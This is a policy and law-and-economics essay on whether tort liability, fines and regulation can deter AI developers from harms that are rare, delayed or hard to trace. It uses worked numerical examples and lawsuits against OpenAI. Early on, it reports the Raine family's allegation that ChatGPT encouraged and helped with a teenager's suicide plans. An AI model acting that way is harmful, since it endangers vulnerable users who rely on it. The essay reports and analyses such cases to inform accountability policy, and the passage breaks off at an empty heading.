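# Can liability and penalties deter AI companies when harms are rare, delayed and hard to trace?

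## What it means for a rule to deter an AI company

Deterrence is the effect that the prospect of a penalty has on a decision. Economists and lawyers have long studied it in drivers, burglars and factory owners. Under an accountability rule, a company or person that causes harm or breaks a safety duty faces a consequence such as court-ordered damages, a regulator's fine, a criminal sentence or the loss of permission to operate. Such a rule deters only if the people making the decision expect the consequence to reach them. Many AI harms are rare, surface late or cannot be traced to one company, and each of these features weakens that expectation.

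Two cases show how far the expectation can vary. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. His parents sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing the family, ChatGPT encouraged the boy's plans and helped with them. A court has yet to test that account, but the family's lawyers can quote what the chatbot wrote.

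The lawsuit over a teenager's suicide affected OpenAI at once, but whether the company will have to pay is still far from settled. On the day the parents filed, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In January 2026 a San Francisco judge joined the case with twelve others for shared handling, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that a judge did not approve the plaintiffs' lead lawyers until August. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on December 1, 2026, some twenty months after the death, describes families who are still learning whether the law can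 hold the developer responsible.

Suppose that in 2033 attackers black out a large region for two weeks in winter, and several thousand people die. Investigators find that the attackers used textbooks, a contractor's stolen password, code from a criminal forum and at least three AI models. One of those models, released in 2027 and withdrawn long before the attack, had explained some technical manuals and corrected some errors in the code. Its developer would probably pay nothing. A plaintiff would have to show that the attack depended on the model's help, using logs that may no longer exist. Even if a claim succeeded, the company might not pay until the late 2030s, and the damages would exceed what it owns. A manager deciding in 2027 how long to test the model therefore has very little financial reason to consider the blackout, though they do have one to consider another death like Adam Raine's.

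### Deterrence and the other aims of penalties

Compensating victims is a different aim from changing conduct, even though one lawsuit can do both. Shavell (2008), in the encyclopedia article *Liability for Accidents*, notes that insurance can compensate people far more cheaply than courts can because, by a number of estimates, the liability system costs a dollar or more in legal and other expenses for every dollar a victim receives. The economic case for liability therefore rests largely on the incentive to reduce risk. Either aim can be achieved without the other. A fine that goes to the treasury may deter without compensating anyone, while a company with full insurance at a flat premium compensates its victims but has no financial reason to take more care.

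Punishment concerns what a wrongdoer deserves, and a penalty can be deserved even if it changes nobody's behavior. Punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation for the victim's loss, serve both punishment and deterrence.

Learning from failure is a separate goal from deterrence, and the two can conflict. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) says a good postmortem after a human error examines both the person's action and the conditions that made the error likely. Engineers also learn much from near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, yet nobody can claim damages for them. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) warn that developers may avoid investigating or documenting a model's risks because the record could later help a plaintiff. They think legislatures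 could reduce the problem, for instance by requiring the investigation. Ramakrishnan, writing alone in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, doubts that any change to the liability rules can adequately fix it.

### Liability, regulation and licensing

Ex post liability is a cost that a court or other authority imposes after harm has happened. Its main form is tort law, under which an injured person sues the injurer for money. Ex ante regulation imposes duties before any harm, such as testing, inspection and reporting. Its strictest form is licensing, which forbids an activity until an authority approves it. Drivers, for example, need a licence, must keep to the speed limit and pay damages after a crash they cause. A speeding fine comes after the offence but does not require an injury, and a fine on an AI company for skipping a required safety test would work the same way.

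Liability comes in two main kinds. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if he failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability he pays for the harm he caused, however careful he was. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from someone's dynamite. The victim can expect payment even if the owner took reasonable precautions, because the law treats such activities as abnormally dangerous. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts are reluctant to add to the list of such activities, and that most do not apply this rule to a dangerous object once the manufacturer has sold it. Product liability law mixes negligence and strict liability in proportions that vary by US state.

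The choice between negligence and strict liability affects what a court has to find out. For negligence, as Shavell explains, the court must work out how much care would have been right and how much the injurer took. For strict liability, it needs to establish only that the harm occurred and that the defendant caused it. With an AI model, most of the evidence about care is inside the company. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* claims defective design and failure to warn under both strict product liability and negligence. Using both is a sensible precaution, since US courts have mostly declined to treat software as a "product" unless it is part of a physical object.

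### From harm to payment

Five things must usually happen before a company pays damages, and a claim can fail at any of them.

Someone able to act on the harm must notice it, and the chance that they do is the detection probability. A death is hard to miss, but a job applicant rejected by a faulty screening model sees an ordinary refusal and may never suspect anything went wrong.

The harm must then be traced to a particular AI system and a responsible company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, gives several reasons why this is hard. Researchers often cannot explain how a given input led a model to a given output. Developers do not publish full information about how they manage risk, so outsiders struggle to connect a harm to a design choice. Responsibility also spreads across the company that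 trained the model, the one that built an application on it, the one that deployed the application, and the user. In an example from van der Merwe and colleagues, a person whose bank login is stolen with AI help may never learn that AI was involved.

A victim must also go to court, which takes money, a lawyer and a loss large enough to justify suing. Shavell gives the example of a harm smaller than the cost of a suit. Since no victim will sue, nobody takes the precaution that would prevent the harm, even if it would cost only a hundredth as much as the harm.

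Liability is also hard to prove, especially when a third person inflicted the injury. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Courts often excuse a defendant when the misuse was unforeseeable, and judges have considerable freedom in deciding what counts as unforeseeable.

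Finally, the victim must be able to collect damages. An injurer that cannot pay the full damages is judgment-proof, and the amount beyond what it can pay does not deter it. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds this problem acute in AI legal services, where providers are often young companies with limited funds.

These steps determine the certainty of a sanction. Severity is its size, and speed is how soon it follows the act. The expected sanction is the amount multiplied by the probability of paying it and discounted for delay. Suppose a harm of $10 million will happen unless the developer takes a precaution that costs $1 million. If a claim has a 90% chance of surviving each of the five steps, the expected payment is $10 million × 0.9⁵, or about $5.9 million. With a 50% chance at each step, it falls to $10 million × 0.5⁵, or about $310,000. If that payment is also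 ten years away and the company discounts future money at 5% a year, it is worth about $190,000 today. The precaution makes financial sense for the company at the higher odds but not at the lower ones, although it prevents the same harm in both cases.

The arithmetic leaves out some of what a company fears. Most viable claims end in settlement, so a company may pay even if nobody proves the claim, though it will presumably offer less when the plaintiff is unlikely to win. Defence lawyers cost money even when the company wins, and bad publicity can begin before a verdict. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider it a weakness that tort cases can last years or even decades, but add that the threat of a long case can itself influence conduct.

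### Traceable, diffuse and catastrophic harm

AI harms fall roughly into three classes, according to the point at which victims fail to get paid. Traceable harm has an identifiable victim and a record that links the injury to a system. Examples include the Raine case and the mass-shooting suits in which the company holds the attacker's chat logs, although the latter are harder to prove. By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over psychological harm, injury and death (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*).

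Diffuse harms, such as a steady flow of false news or a gradual loss of privacy, are small or slow and spread over many people. No single person loses enough to sue, and often no single company caused the loss. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence of how companies see such harms. Companies that file with the US securities regulator must disclose the risks a reasonable investor would care about, so their filings give a rough guide to which harms they expect to cost them money. The paper compares 1,901 AI incidents with the filings made before and after each one. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power.

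The gap in what companies had disclosed beforehand was still 52 percentage points among the 13 companies with incidents of both kinds, so it does not merely reflect different companies having different kinds of incident. However, Allmendinger and colleagues observed disclosures, not costs, so they cannot rule out that some companies paid for social harms without disclosing it. Their sample also excludes OpenAI and other companies that do not file with the regulator.

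Catastrophic harm is very rare and too large for any company to compensate. The blackout would be an example even if investigators had perfect logs. A company worth $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion whether the damage is $100 billion or $1 trillion, so the threat of liability gives it no reason to prefer the smaller disaster. Judges may also cut such awards, because they sometimes regard "enormous" liability as unfair.

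The boundaries between the classes are not strict. A smaller attack with known victims is not traceable in this sense if no logs survive, and a company can make a traceable harm untraceable by deleting its records.

### Who is to be deterred

The people inside a company make its decisions, and a single harm may involve several companies. The developer builds the model, and the deployer is the company or person that puts it to use. A developer can fix a fault for every customer at once, but Bengio and colleagues note that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks falling behind less cautious rivals. A deployer knows the setting and decides how much authority the system gets, but it usually cannot alter the model and may have few assets to lose.

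When several parties contribute to a harm, holding only one of them liable leaves the others with little reason to take care. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Under current rules, a person who signs off an agent's final action can be held liable, but whoever designed the faulty component behind the mistake is not. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that holding a person accountable for an AI agent's actions does not deter harm if that person could not practicably have prevented them.

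Incentives also differ within the company. An executive gains from an early launch within months and may have left by the time a judgment arrives, which is one reason to sue executives personally, as the Raines did with Altman. Thousands of engineers and other staff may contribute to one product, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) observes that often no individual intends or foresees the harm, which instead emerges from poor data or missing tests. The paper considers making the developers liable as a group. Courts would then not have to find the guilty employee, but a share of a group penalty may be too small for any one engineer to notice. The Raines' lawyers also included ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors among the defendants, which leaves open who else might be held liable.

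The lawsuits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, show why these distinctions matter. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that OpenAI's systems had flagged the alleged shooter's account for gun violence eight months earlier, and that the company closed the account without telling the police. The plaintiffs allege that safety staff recommended a report and the public relations team overruled them, which OpenAI denies. If the plaintiffs are right, the prospect of damages would have needed to influence the public relations team, since the safety staff already wanted to report. If OpenAI is right, its investigators made a difficult judgment about a threat, and a larger penalty might mostly lead them to report more users to the police.

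### The case for liability and the case for approval first

Supporters of liability argue that whoever creates a risk should bear its cost. Weil argues that AI developers "should pay for what they screw up." On this view, a company that expects to pay will look for cheap precautions that no official has thought of, and will keep looking even after it has met every formal requirement. Supporters also argue that regulators cannot write the right rules in advance. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) holds that even sophisticated pre-release checks cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only once a system is in use. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that a court can judge each case once its facts are known, and that an industry will find it harder to capture many courts than one agency.

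The opposing view is that liability comes too late and too rarely to control the worst risks, so an authority should approve dangerous systems before release. Approval does not depend on anyone tracing a harm afterwards. In the blackout example, an authority could have demanded tests in 2027, while the developer still existed and could still change the model. Unlike liability, approval also does not rely on the company's own opinion of its product. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the companies keenest to release may be those that most underestimate the danger, and so will fear lawsuits least.

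An approval system is only as good as the authority's tests, and it delays harmless products along with dangerous ones. Liability, especially strict liability, can also discourage useful work, because a developer pays for the harm it causes but does not collect the full value of the benefits it creates. Economists since Shavell have treated the choice as depending on who has the information and whether the injurer can pay. Legal scholars of AI still disagree, and *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 US experts because nobody knows how well the various legal measures would work. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to pick one, but they think the two can be combined, with tort law filling the gap until regulation arrives and supporting it afterwards.

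## Economic models of penalties for rare, delayed and untraceable harm

Economists who study deterrence usually treat a penalty as one more cost to weigh against a gain. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, supposed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and money. Say the offence brings an income Y, the chance of conviction is p, and conviction carries a punishment worth f in money. The offender's expected utility is then

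EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U is the satisfaction that a given sum of money brings. Raising either p or f lowers the total, so either can deter. For someone indifferent to risk the formula reduces to Y − pf, and a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine deters exactly as much as a certain fine of $100,000.

Catching people takes police, judges and juries, while a fine only moves money from one party to another. Becker therefore concluded that, if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. He noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is so harsh. The policy can also fail with companies because they can run out of money or hide the evidence.

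Attitudes to risk also determine whether the certainty or the severity of punishment matters more. Becker showed that offenders who like risk respond more to a rise in the probability of punishment than to an equal percentage rise in the penalty, while offenders who dislike risk respond more to the penalty. Risk neutrality is a reasonable starting assumption for a large company, because shareholders who own many stocks can bear a loss on one of them, although its managers cannot spread the risk to their careers in the same way.

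The formula has no dates in it. A company that pays years after the harm can invest the money in the meantime, so for a company indifferent to risk

expected sanction = p × f ÷ (1 + r)^t

where r is the yearly rate at which it discounts future money and t is the number of years until it pays.

### A $40 million safeguard

Suppose a developer could spend $40 million this year on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident during the year from 2% to 1%. The safeguard would prevent an expected $100 million of harm, so society would come out $60 million ahead if the developer bought it. Under strict liability, if the developer paid every time and at once, its expected liability would also fall by $100 million, and it would buy the safeguard to save money. Shavell gives the general version in a 2005 survey of accident liability. An injurer who pays for all the harm he causes will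 choose the level of care that minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm, which is also the level society would choose.

Now suppose the company is held liable in only 30% of cases and pays eight years after the accident, without interest. At the company's discount rate of 12% a year, a dollar due in eight years is worth about 40 cents today (1 ÷ 1.12⁸). The company's saving is $100 million × 0.30 × 0.404, or about $12 million, so it does not buy the precaution. Interest on the award would cancel the effect of delay only if the court charged 12%. With interest at 5%, the saving is only about $18 million.

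The standard remedy is a damages multiplier. If a company pays for only a share p of the harms it causes, multiplying the damages by 1/p brings its average payment back up to the full harm. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If p is 30%, the multiplier is 3.33. Adjusting for delay multiplies this by about 2.48, to about 8.25, so a $10 billion accident would lead to a judgment of $82.5 billion.

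| Damages rule | Developer's saving from the safeguard | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|
| Full damages, always and at once | $100 million | Yes |
| Liability in 30% of cases, paid at once | $30 million | No |
| Liability in 30% of cases, paid after eight years | $12 million | No |
| The same, with damages multiplied by 3.33 | $40.4 million | Barely |
| The same, with damages multiplied by 8.25 | $100 million | Yes |
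| The same, but the company can pay only $30 billion | $36 million | No |

American courts usually award punitive damages only if the defendant behaved egregiously. Calandrillo (2012) finds no economic justification for that requirement and argues that courts should award punitive damages even without egregious conduct if the defendant has escaped liability before, by design or by luck. The two approaches would often produce different results for AI companies. A careless but well-meaning firm whose screening model wrongly rejects thousands of applicants, few of whom ever find out, would face a large multiplier under the economic rule but probably no punitive damages under the usual legal one. After a shocking death with a complete chat log and parents who are bound to sue, the company would probably face punitive damages under the legal rule but little or no multiplier under the economic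 one.

The economic rule is hard for courts to apply because a judge would have to estimate how many similar harms never reached a courtroom, and those cases leave no record. If 30% of harms reach court and the judge guesses 60%, the company pays half of what it should. Guessing too low is also a problem, because Shavell shows that under strict liability, damages above the expected harm lead firms to take wasteful precautions and cut back useful activity. Large awards also give victims a reason to overspend on litigation, since a victim might win eight times the loss. Shavell points out in discussing legal costs that a fine paid to the state avoids this.

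### When the company cannot pay

The last row of the table shows the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an injurer with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. He will treat the accident as if it had cost $30,000, because he cannot lose more. Shavell also describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on safety. In the model, care under strict liability rises with the injurer's assets, and below some level of assets the injurer takes no care.

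Unlike that utility, the $30 billion developer could pay for its accident three times over. But when damages must be 8.25 times the harm, it faces the full incentive only for accidents of up to about $3.6 billion. Low probability, long delay and limited assets therefore compound one another, because a penalty large enough to offset the first two will often be more than any company can pay.

Negligence deters better than strict liability when a company's assets are too small to cover the harm. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, whereas under strict liability, care only reduces its expected liability. In the example, suppose a court would treat the missing safeguard as negligent. Without the safeguard, the developer faces a 2% chance of losing its $30 billion, an expected loss of about $73 million after discounting for delay and the chance of escaping liability.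 That is more than the safeguard's $40 million cost, so the developer buys it.

However, under common law, a negligent party pays only for harm that proper care would have prevented. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) illustrates this with an example from the legal scholar Marcel Kahan. If a stadium has a nine-foot fence but should have a ten-foot one, the owner should pay only for balls that clear the fence at between nine and ten feet, because a proper fence would not have stopped higher ones. The developer's safeguard would likewise prevent only half of the accidents. If courts could tell which half, the saving would drop back to $36 million. If they could not, each plaintiff could show only a 50% chance that the safeguard would have helped, which is not "more likely than not", and the developer might never pay anything.

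A second weakness of negligence is that it can allow too much of a harmful activity. Even with the safeguard in place, the model still carries a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion accident, or $100 million a year in expected harm, and a careful developer is not liable for any of it. If the model makes a profit of $60 million a year, the developer will release it even though the public would be better off without it. Under strict liability with full payment, the developer would not release it.

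Firms that could not pay for all the harm they might cause have less reason to buy liability insurance. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses he would never have borne. Whether a policy improves safety depends on what the insurer can observe. If the insurer can check for a safety device and set the premium accordingly, the firm has a reason to install it. But cover makes a utility less careful if the insurer cannot judge, for instance, how well it trains its operators. Firms can also make themselves judgment-proof by moving dangerous work into thinly funded subsidiaries, and studies of hazardous industries have found some doing so.

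A tax on risk avoids the problem by charging for the chance of harm in advance. In Shavell's example, a release of pollution has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage. A firm with $100,000 could not pay for the damage, but it could easily pay a tax of $10,000. Applied to the developer, the tax would be $200 million a year without the safeguard and $100 million with it, due at once and without tracing an accident. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, concludes that the state should still use liability fully and add a tax only to make up for suits that nobody brings. To tax AI this way, someone has to estimate the 2% and 1% risks before anything has gone wrong, whereas strict liability requires only the size of the harm after it happens.

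### When nobody can tell who caused the harm

So far we have treated the chance of paying as a single number, but it changes abruptly when causation is uncertain. Ben-Shahar writes that the origin of an injury may be unclear because several sources created similar risks at the same time, or because the injury appeared long after the act. Both situations are common with AI, and the law's usual test works badly for them.

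Suppose 100 patients a year in a hospital network would have a missed diagnosis whatever software their doctors used. The network installs an AI triage system that adds 60 more, and nobody can tell the 60 from the 100. The probability that the AI caused any one patient's missed diagnosis is 60 ÷ 160, or 37.5%. Under a more-likely-than-not test, every patient loses and the developer pays nothing for the 60 injuries it caused. If the system instead adds 150 cases, the probability is 150 ÷ 250, or 60%, so all 250 patients win and the developer also pays for the 100 injuries it did not cause.

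A developer whose system adds 60 cases could therefore let that rise to 95 without owing any damages. One whose system adds 150 would save 40 awards by cutting the number to 110, but 250 awards by cutting it to 100. It would then have no financial reason to cut further. Legal scholars call the first developer's situation "recurring misses", because the same party escapes liability every time. A damages multiplier cannot fix this, because the developer owes no damages to multiply.

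Under proportional liability, the developer pays every victim a share of the loss equal to the probability that it caused that loss. In the first case it pays 37.5% of 160 losses, or 60 full losses. In the second it pays 60% of 250, or 150. In general, if the AI causes *a* cases and other sources cause *b*, the developer pays *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*) of the loss in *a* + *b* cases, which always equals the *a* losses it caused. *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (Shavell, 1983) concludes that this rule is superior to every other criterion and leads to ideal behaviour within the model.

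Courts have used market share as a proxy for the probability that a firm caused a harm. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that harmed some of the daughters of women who had taken it in pregnancy. Victims often could not identify which manufacturer had made the pills, so the court held each manufacturer liable for every victim's loss in proportion to its market share. Shavell notes that market share does not reflect whose product is safer, so a firm that makes a safer drug than its rivals does not face lower liability for it. Ben-Shahar reports a related objection from the economist Anthony Marino that a firm with a small share bears the whole cost of its own precautions, while its rivals get part of the benefit through lower liability. Both objections would matter among AI developers with very different safety practices.

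Ben-Shahar sets out David Kaye's argument that the traditional all-or-nothing test produces the smallest errors. If a plaintiff loses $100 and there is a 40% chance that the defendant caused the loss, the defendant pays nothing under the traditional test, and the expected error is $40. Under the proportional rule he pays $40, which is $60 too little if he caused the loss and $40 too much if he did not, so the expected error is $48. Saul Levmore adds that the all-or-nothing test gives plaintiffs more reason to look for evidence. Proportional liability also brings more suits with more defendants in each, and courts must estimate an exact probability for each defendant instead of deciding yes or no.

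The disagreement is mostly about what courts are for. Kaye's measure is right if the aim is to settle past disputes with the fewest mistakes. Deterrence depends on what the developer expects before it acts, and the proportional rule is clearly better for that purpose, provided somebody can estimate the probabilities. For the triage system, that requires a reliable count of missed diagnoses before and after the hospitals installed it. There is often no such baseline for false news or lost privacy.

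When evidence is missing, Ariel Porat and Alex Stein propose holding a party liable for the uncertainty itself if that party created it or could best have prevented it. Ben-Shahar also describes this approach. A company that deleted its logs would have to pay for deleting them, which would give it a reason to keep them. A more radical rule would let people exposed to a risk collect its expected cost immediately, whether or not they ever fall ill. This removes the delay, which the other rules leave in place, but it gives many healthy people a windfall and gives each claimant only a small sum to sue for. Proposals for punitive damages after AI near misses draw on the same idea of charging for risk.

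### Penalties that lead companies to hide harm or stop looking

The models above treat the chance of being caught as fixed, but in practice a company can often change it. The economist Arun Malik built this into a model of enforcement in 1990, in which offenders can spend money to lower their chance of punishment. They spend more when the fine is higher, so the enormous fine that Becker's argument favours carries the cost of this extra spending.

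Multiplying damages to make up for a low chance of liability can give a company reason to destroy evidence. Suppose an AI company has caused $100 million of harm and has a 30% chance of being held liable. Destroying enough evidence to cut that chance to 10% would cost it $50 million, including legal risk and the loss of useful engineering data. Under ordinary damages, this would save the company an expected $20 million, so it keeps the evidence. If damages are multiplied by 3.33, it would save about $67 million, so the company destroys the evidence. Victims can then expect $33 million, only slightly more than the $30 million they could expect without the multiplier. The multiplier still deters harm, because it raises the company's total expected cost from $30 million to about $83 million. But most of that goes to concealment, and other developers can't learn from the destroyed evidence.

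A company can also avoid evidence by never collecting it. Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman analysed this in 1997 for crimes that employees commit on a company's behalf. Internal policing reduces the number of crimes, but it also exposes more of the remaining ones, and the company pays for those. The same arithmetic applies to AI incidents. Suppose a deployer that does no monitoring has ten harmful incidents a year, and one of them leads to a $10 million payment. With monitoring it has only six, but its own records help plaintiffs win on 30% of them, so it pays $18 million on average. Monitoring prevents four incidents but adds $8 million to what the company pays. Raising all damages fivefold weakens the incentive to monitor further, because the added payment grows to $40 million.

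The Tumbler Ridge suits illustrate why a general counsel might see monitoring as a legal risk. The plaintiffs' case draws on the fact that OpenAI's own systems had flagged the alleged shooter's account. A company that scanned nothing would have had no flag to explain, though it might face a claim for failing to scan.

Arlen and Kraakman's remedy, which builds on such a claim, would make the penalty depend on whether the company policed itself, reported what it found and cooperated afterwards. In the example, damages might stay at $10 million per case for a deployer that monitors and rise to $30 million for one that does not. The deployer would then expect to pay $18 million if it monitors and $30 million if it does not, so monitoring is worthwhile if it costs less than $12 million. The remedy requires a court or agency to tell real monitoring from monitoring done for show, which is difficult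 when the technique is as new as automated review of AI logs.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that an enforcer can reward confession without weakening deterrence, by charging a company that reports itself slightly less than it would expect to pay if it kept quiet. In the earlier example of a $100 million harm, the chance of detection is 30% and the penalty on detection is $333 million. A company that keeps quiet expects to pay about $100 million, so it will confess if the penalty for doing so is $99 million. Its expected penalty barely changes, so it has practically the same incentive to be careful. The enforcer also has fewer cases to investigate, and the harm comes to light while there may still be time to limit it.

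How well leniency for self-reporting works for AI depends on the expected penalty for staying silent. For the developer with $30 billion, a 30% chance of losing everything in eight years is equivalent to losing about $3.6 billion today. If the fine for reporting the $10 billion accident were higher than that, the developer would do better to stay silent, so the fine could be at most about 36% of the harm. An agency can reduce its own fine for a company that reports, but it usually cannot promise that private plaintiffs will not use the report. A company also cannot report harm it does not know about, so the problem of the company that chose not to look remains.

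### Four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation

Regulators have weaknesses too, so these weaknesses of liability do not by themselves show that regulation would do better. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that the choice should depend on four factors. Liability is favoured when private parties know more about the risk than the authority does, and regulation when injurers lack the assets to pay for the harm or are likely to escape suit. The fourth factor is administrative cost, which favours liability because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors must visit careful and careless parties alike.

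Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) analyzes how to combine liability and regulation. In the model, each firm knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only the spread of harms across the industry. The regulator therefore has to set one standard for all firms, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability leads each firm to match its care to its own risk, but firms still take too little care because they may escape suit or lack the money to pay.

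When regulation and liability are used together, the regulatory standard sets a minimum level of care, and liability leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. This lets the regulator set the minimum lower than if it acted alone, which spares the safest firms some needless expense. In Shavell's numerical example, firms could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best standard for a regulator acting alone would require each firm to spend $86.12 on care.

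| Firm's assets | Chance of being sued | Better tool on its own | Best standard when both apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

Using both tools works better than using either alone in the first two rows. In the last row, the threat of a suit is too weak to move any firm above the standard, so liability adds nothing. Shavell's general result is that using both is usually best, except when firms are very likely to escape suit or are very short of money. The developer in the $40 million example expects to bear about 12% of the harm it causes, well below the 50% at which liability stopped helping in Shavell's example. The numbers do not transfer directly, but some AI harms may fall under the exception.

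In an extension of the model, Shavell lets the regulator know something about the danger that firms do not, and that is too technical to convey easily. If the danger is greater than firms believe, the best standard rises, because firms that underestimate a risk will take too little care even if they expect to pay for the harm. If it is smaller, liability alone may already produce more than enough care, and the best standard can fall to zero. A government with intelligence about attackers might know more than AI developers in this way, but developers will nearly always know more about how a given AI model behaves.

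The four considerations lead to fairly different conclusions for the three classes of AI harm. Liability suits traceable harm best. The developer knows its product better than an agency does, a large developer can afford to compensate a family, and a bereaved family with a chat log has the motive and the evidence to sue. Shavell shows that customers who understand the risks will pay less for a dangerous product, which may make liability unnecessary. But few chatbot users can judge the risks, and a stranger whom a user attacks is not a customer. Liability is weaker against a small deployer with few assets, even when the harm is traceable.

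Diffuse harm resembles the pollution cases that Shavell uses to argue for regulation over liability. People exposed to an odourless carcinogen may not know they are being harmed, and when pollution affects millions, separate suits probably cost more than the alternatives. The main obstacle to deterrence is that a company's chance of escaping liability can be close to certainty, even though it can usually afford to pay. If one harm in a thousand led to a payment, economic models would set that payment at 1,000 times the harm, and it is hard to imagine a court awarding that much. That leaves regulation or a tax, but an agency can set a sensible standard only if it can measure the harm. It could test a hiring model for bias on sample applications, but it may know as little as the victims about the gradual effect of AI-written news on public knowledge.

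For catastrophic harm, a company's limited ability to pay weakens deterrence the most. A company with $30 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can cover 3% of it, and after discounting for delay and the chance of escaping liability, the expected penalty is about a third of one percent of the harm. The best argument against an approval system is that it costs money every year, even when nothing happens, but it can still be worth having. A one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster amounts to $100 million a year in expected harm, so an agency that halved the chance would be worth up to $50 million a year. It would not be worth having if it cost several times that much or barely reduced the risk. Shavell's model doesn't help with the question of knowledge here, because it assumes that either the firm or the regulator knows how much harm is possible, and before a new kind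 of catastrophe perhaps neither does.

Shavell observed in 1983 that the law already followed roughly this pattern. Countries left falling trees and street collisions to liability, but regulated hazards whose effects were hard to trace, appeared only after many years, or were spread so thinly over so many people that nobody would sue. Most risky activities were subject to both, and meeting a regulatory requirement did not generally protect a firm from a suit. He called the match very approximate and noted that interest groups shape the actual choices.

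### What the models assume about companies

The central assumption of these models is that people look ahead and act rationally, choosing whatever gives them the highest expected utility (Shavell 2002, *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*). Models of firms usually go further and assume that companies maximise profits, are indifferent to risk and know how much each precaution would reduce the danger. Becker, however, denied that his own approach required perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation.

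The assumption that the developer knows its risks is probably the weakest one for AI. The developer in the example knew that its safeguard would cut the yearly risk from 2% to 1%. A real developer has no accident record to learn this from and must guess. Suppose it guesses 0.2% and 0.1% instead. It then expects the safeguard to prevent only $10 million of harm, and would refuse to pay $40 million for it even if courts traced every accident and collected full damages immediately. Larger damages could persuade it to buy the safeguard, but they would have to offset its optimism as well as its chance of escaping liability, and courts are even less able to measure the optimism.

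The cost of care is also harder to estimate in practice than in the models. For a company racing its rivals, the cost of a safeguard includes the revenue it loses by releasing a month later, which may be far more than the $40 million it pays its engineers. Applying the same liability to all rivals reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a rival that has few assets or is outside the court's reach has less to fear.

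The models also give a company a single discount rate, although the executives who make its decisions may leave before a court rules against it. Shavell lists criminal liability among the remedies for firms that cannot pay, reasoning that someone with little money at stake may still fear prison. The same reasoning would apply to managers with little of their own money at stake.

Mistakes can also have the opposite effect. OpenAI published its post about safeguards on the day the Raines sued. A judgment was then years away and far from certain, so a calculation of discounted damages would hardly explain the timing. Publicity, worried customers or the conscience of its staff might explain it. A vivid case may therefore influence a company more than the formula predicts, and a harm that nobody reports may influence it less.

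## Crime studies and laboratory experiments on certainty, severity and speed

For a company indifferent to risk, doubling a penalty and doubling the chance of paying it should have the same effect. Criminologists have spent more than fifty years testing whether offenders behave that way, and most have concluded that the chance of getting caught matters much more than the size of the punishment. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017), a review of economic research mainly from the previous two decades, found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and far less that it responds to harsher sentences. Durlauf and Nagin (2009) had reached much the same view in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*. They tentatively concluded that governments could probably reduce crime without spending more by moving money from prisons to police.

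### Police patrols and prison sentences

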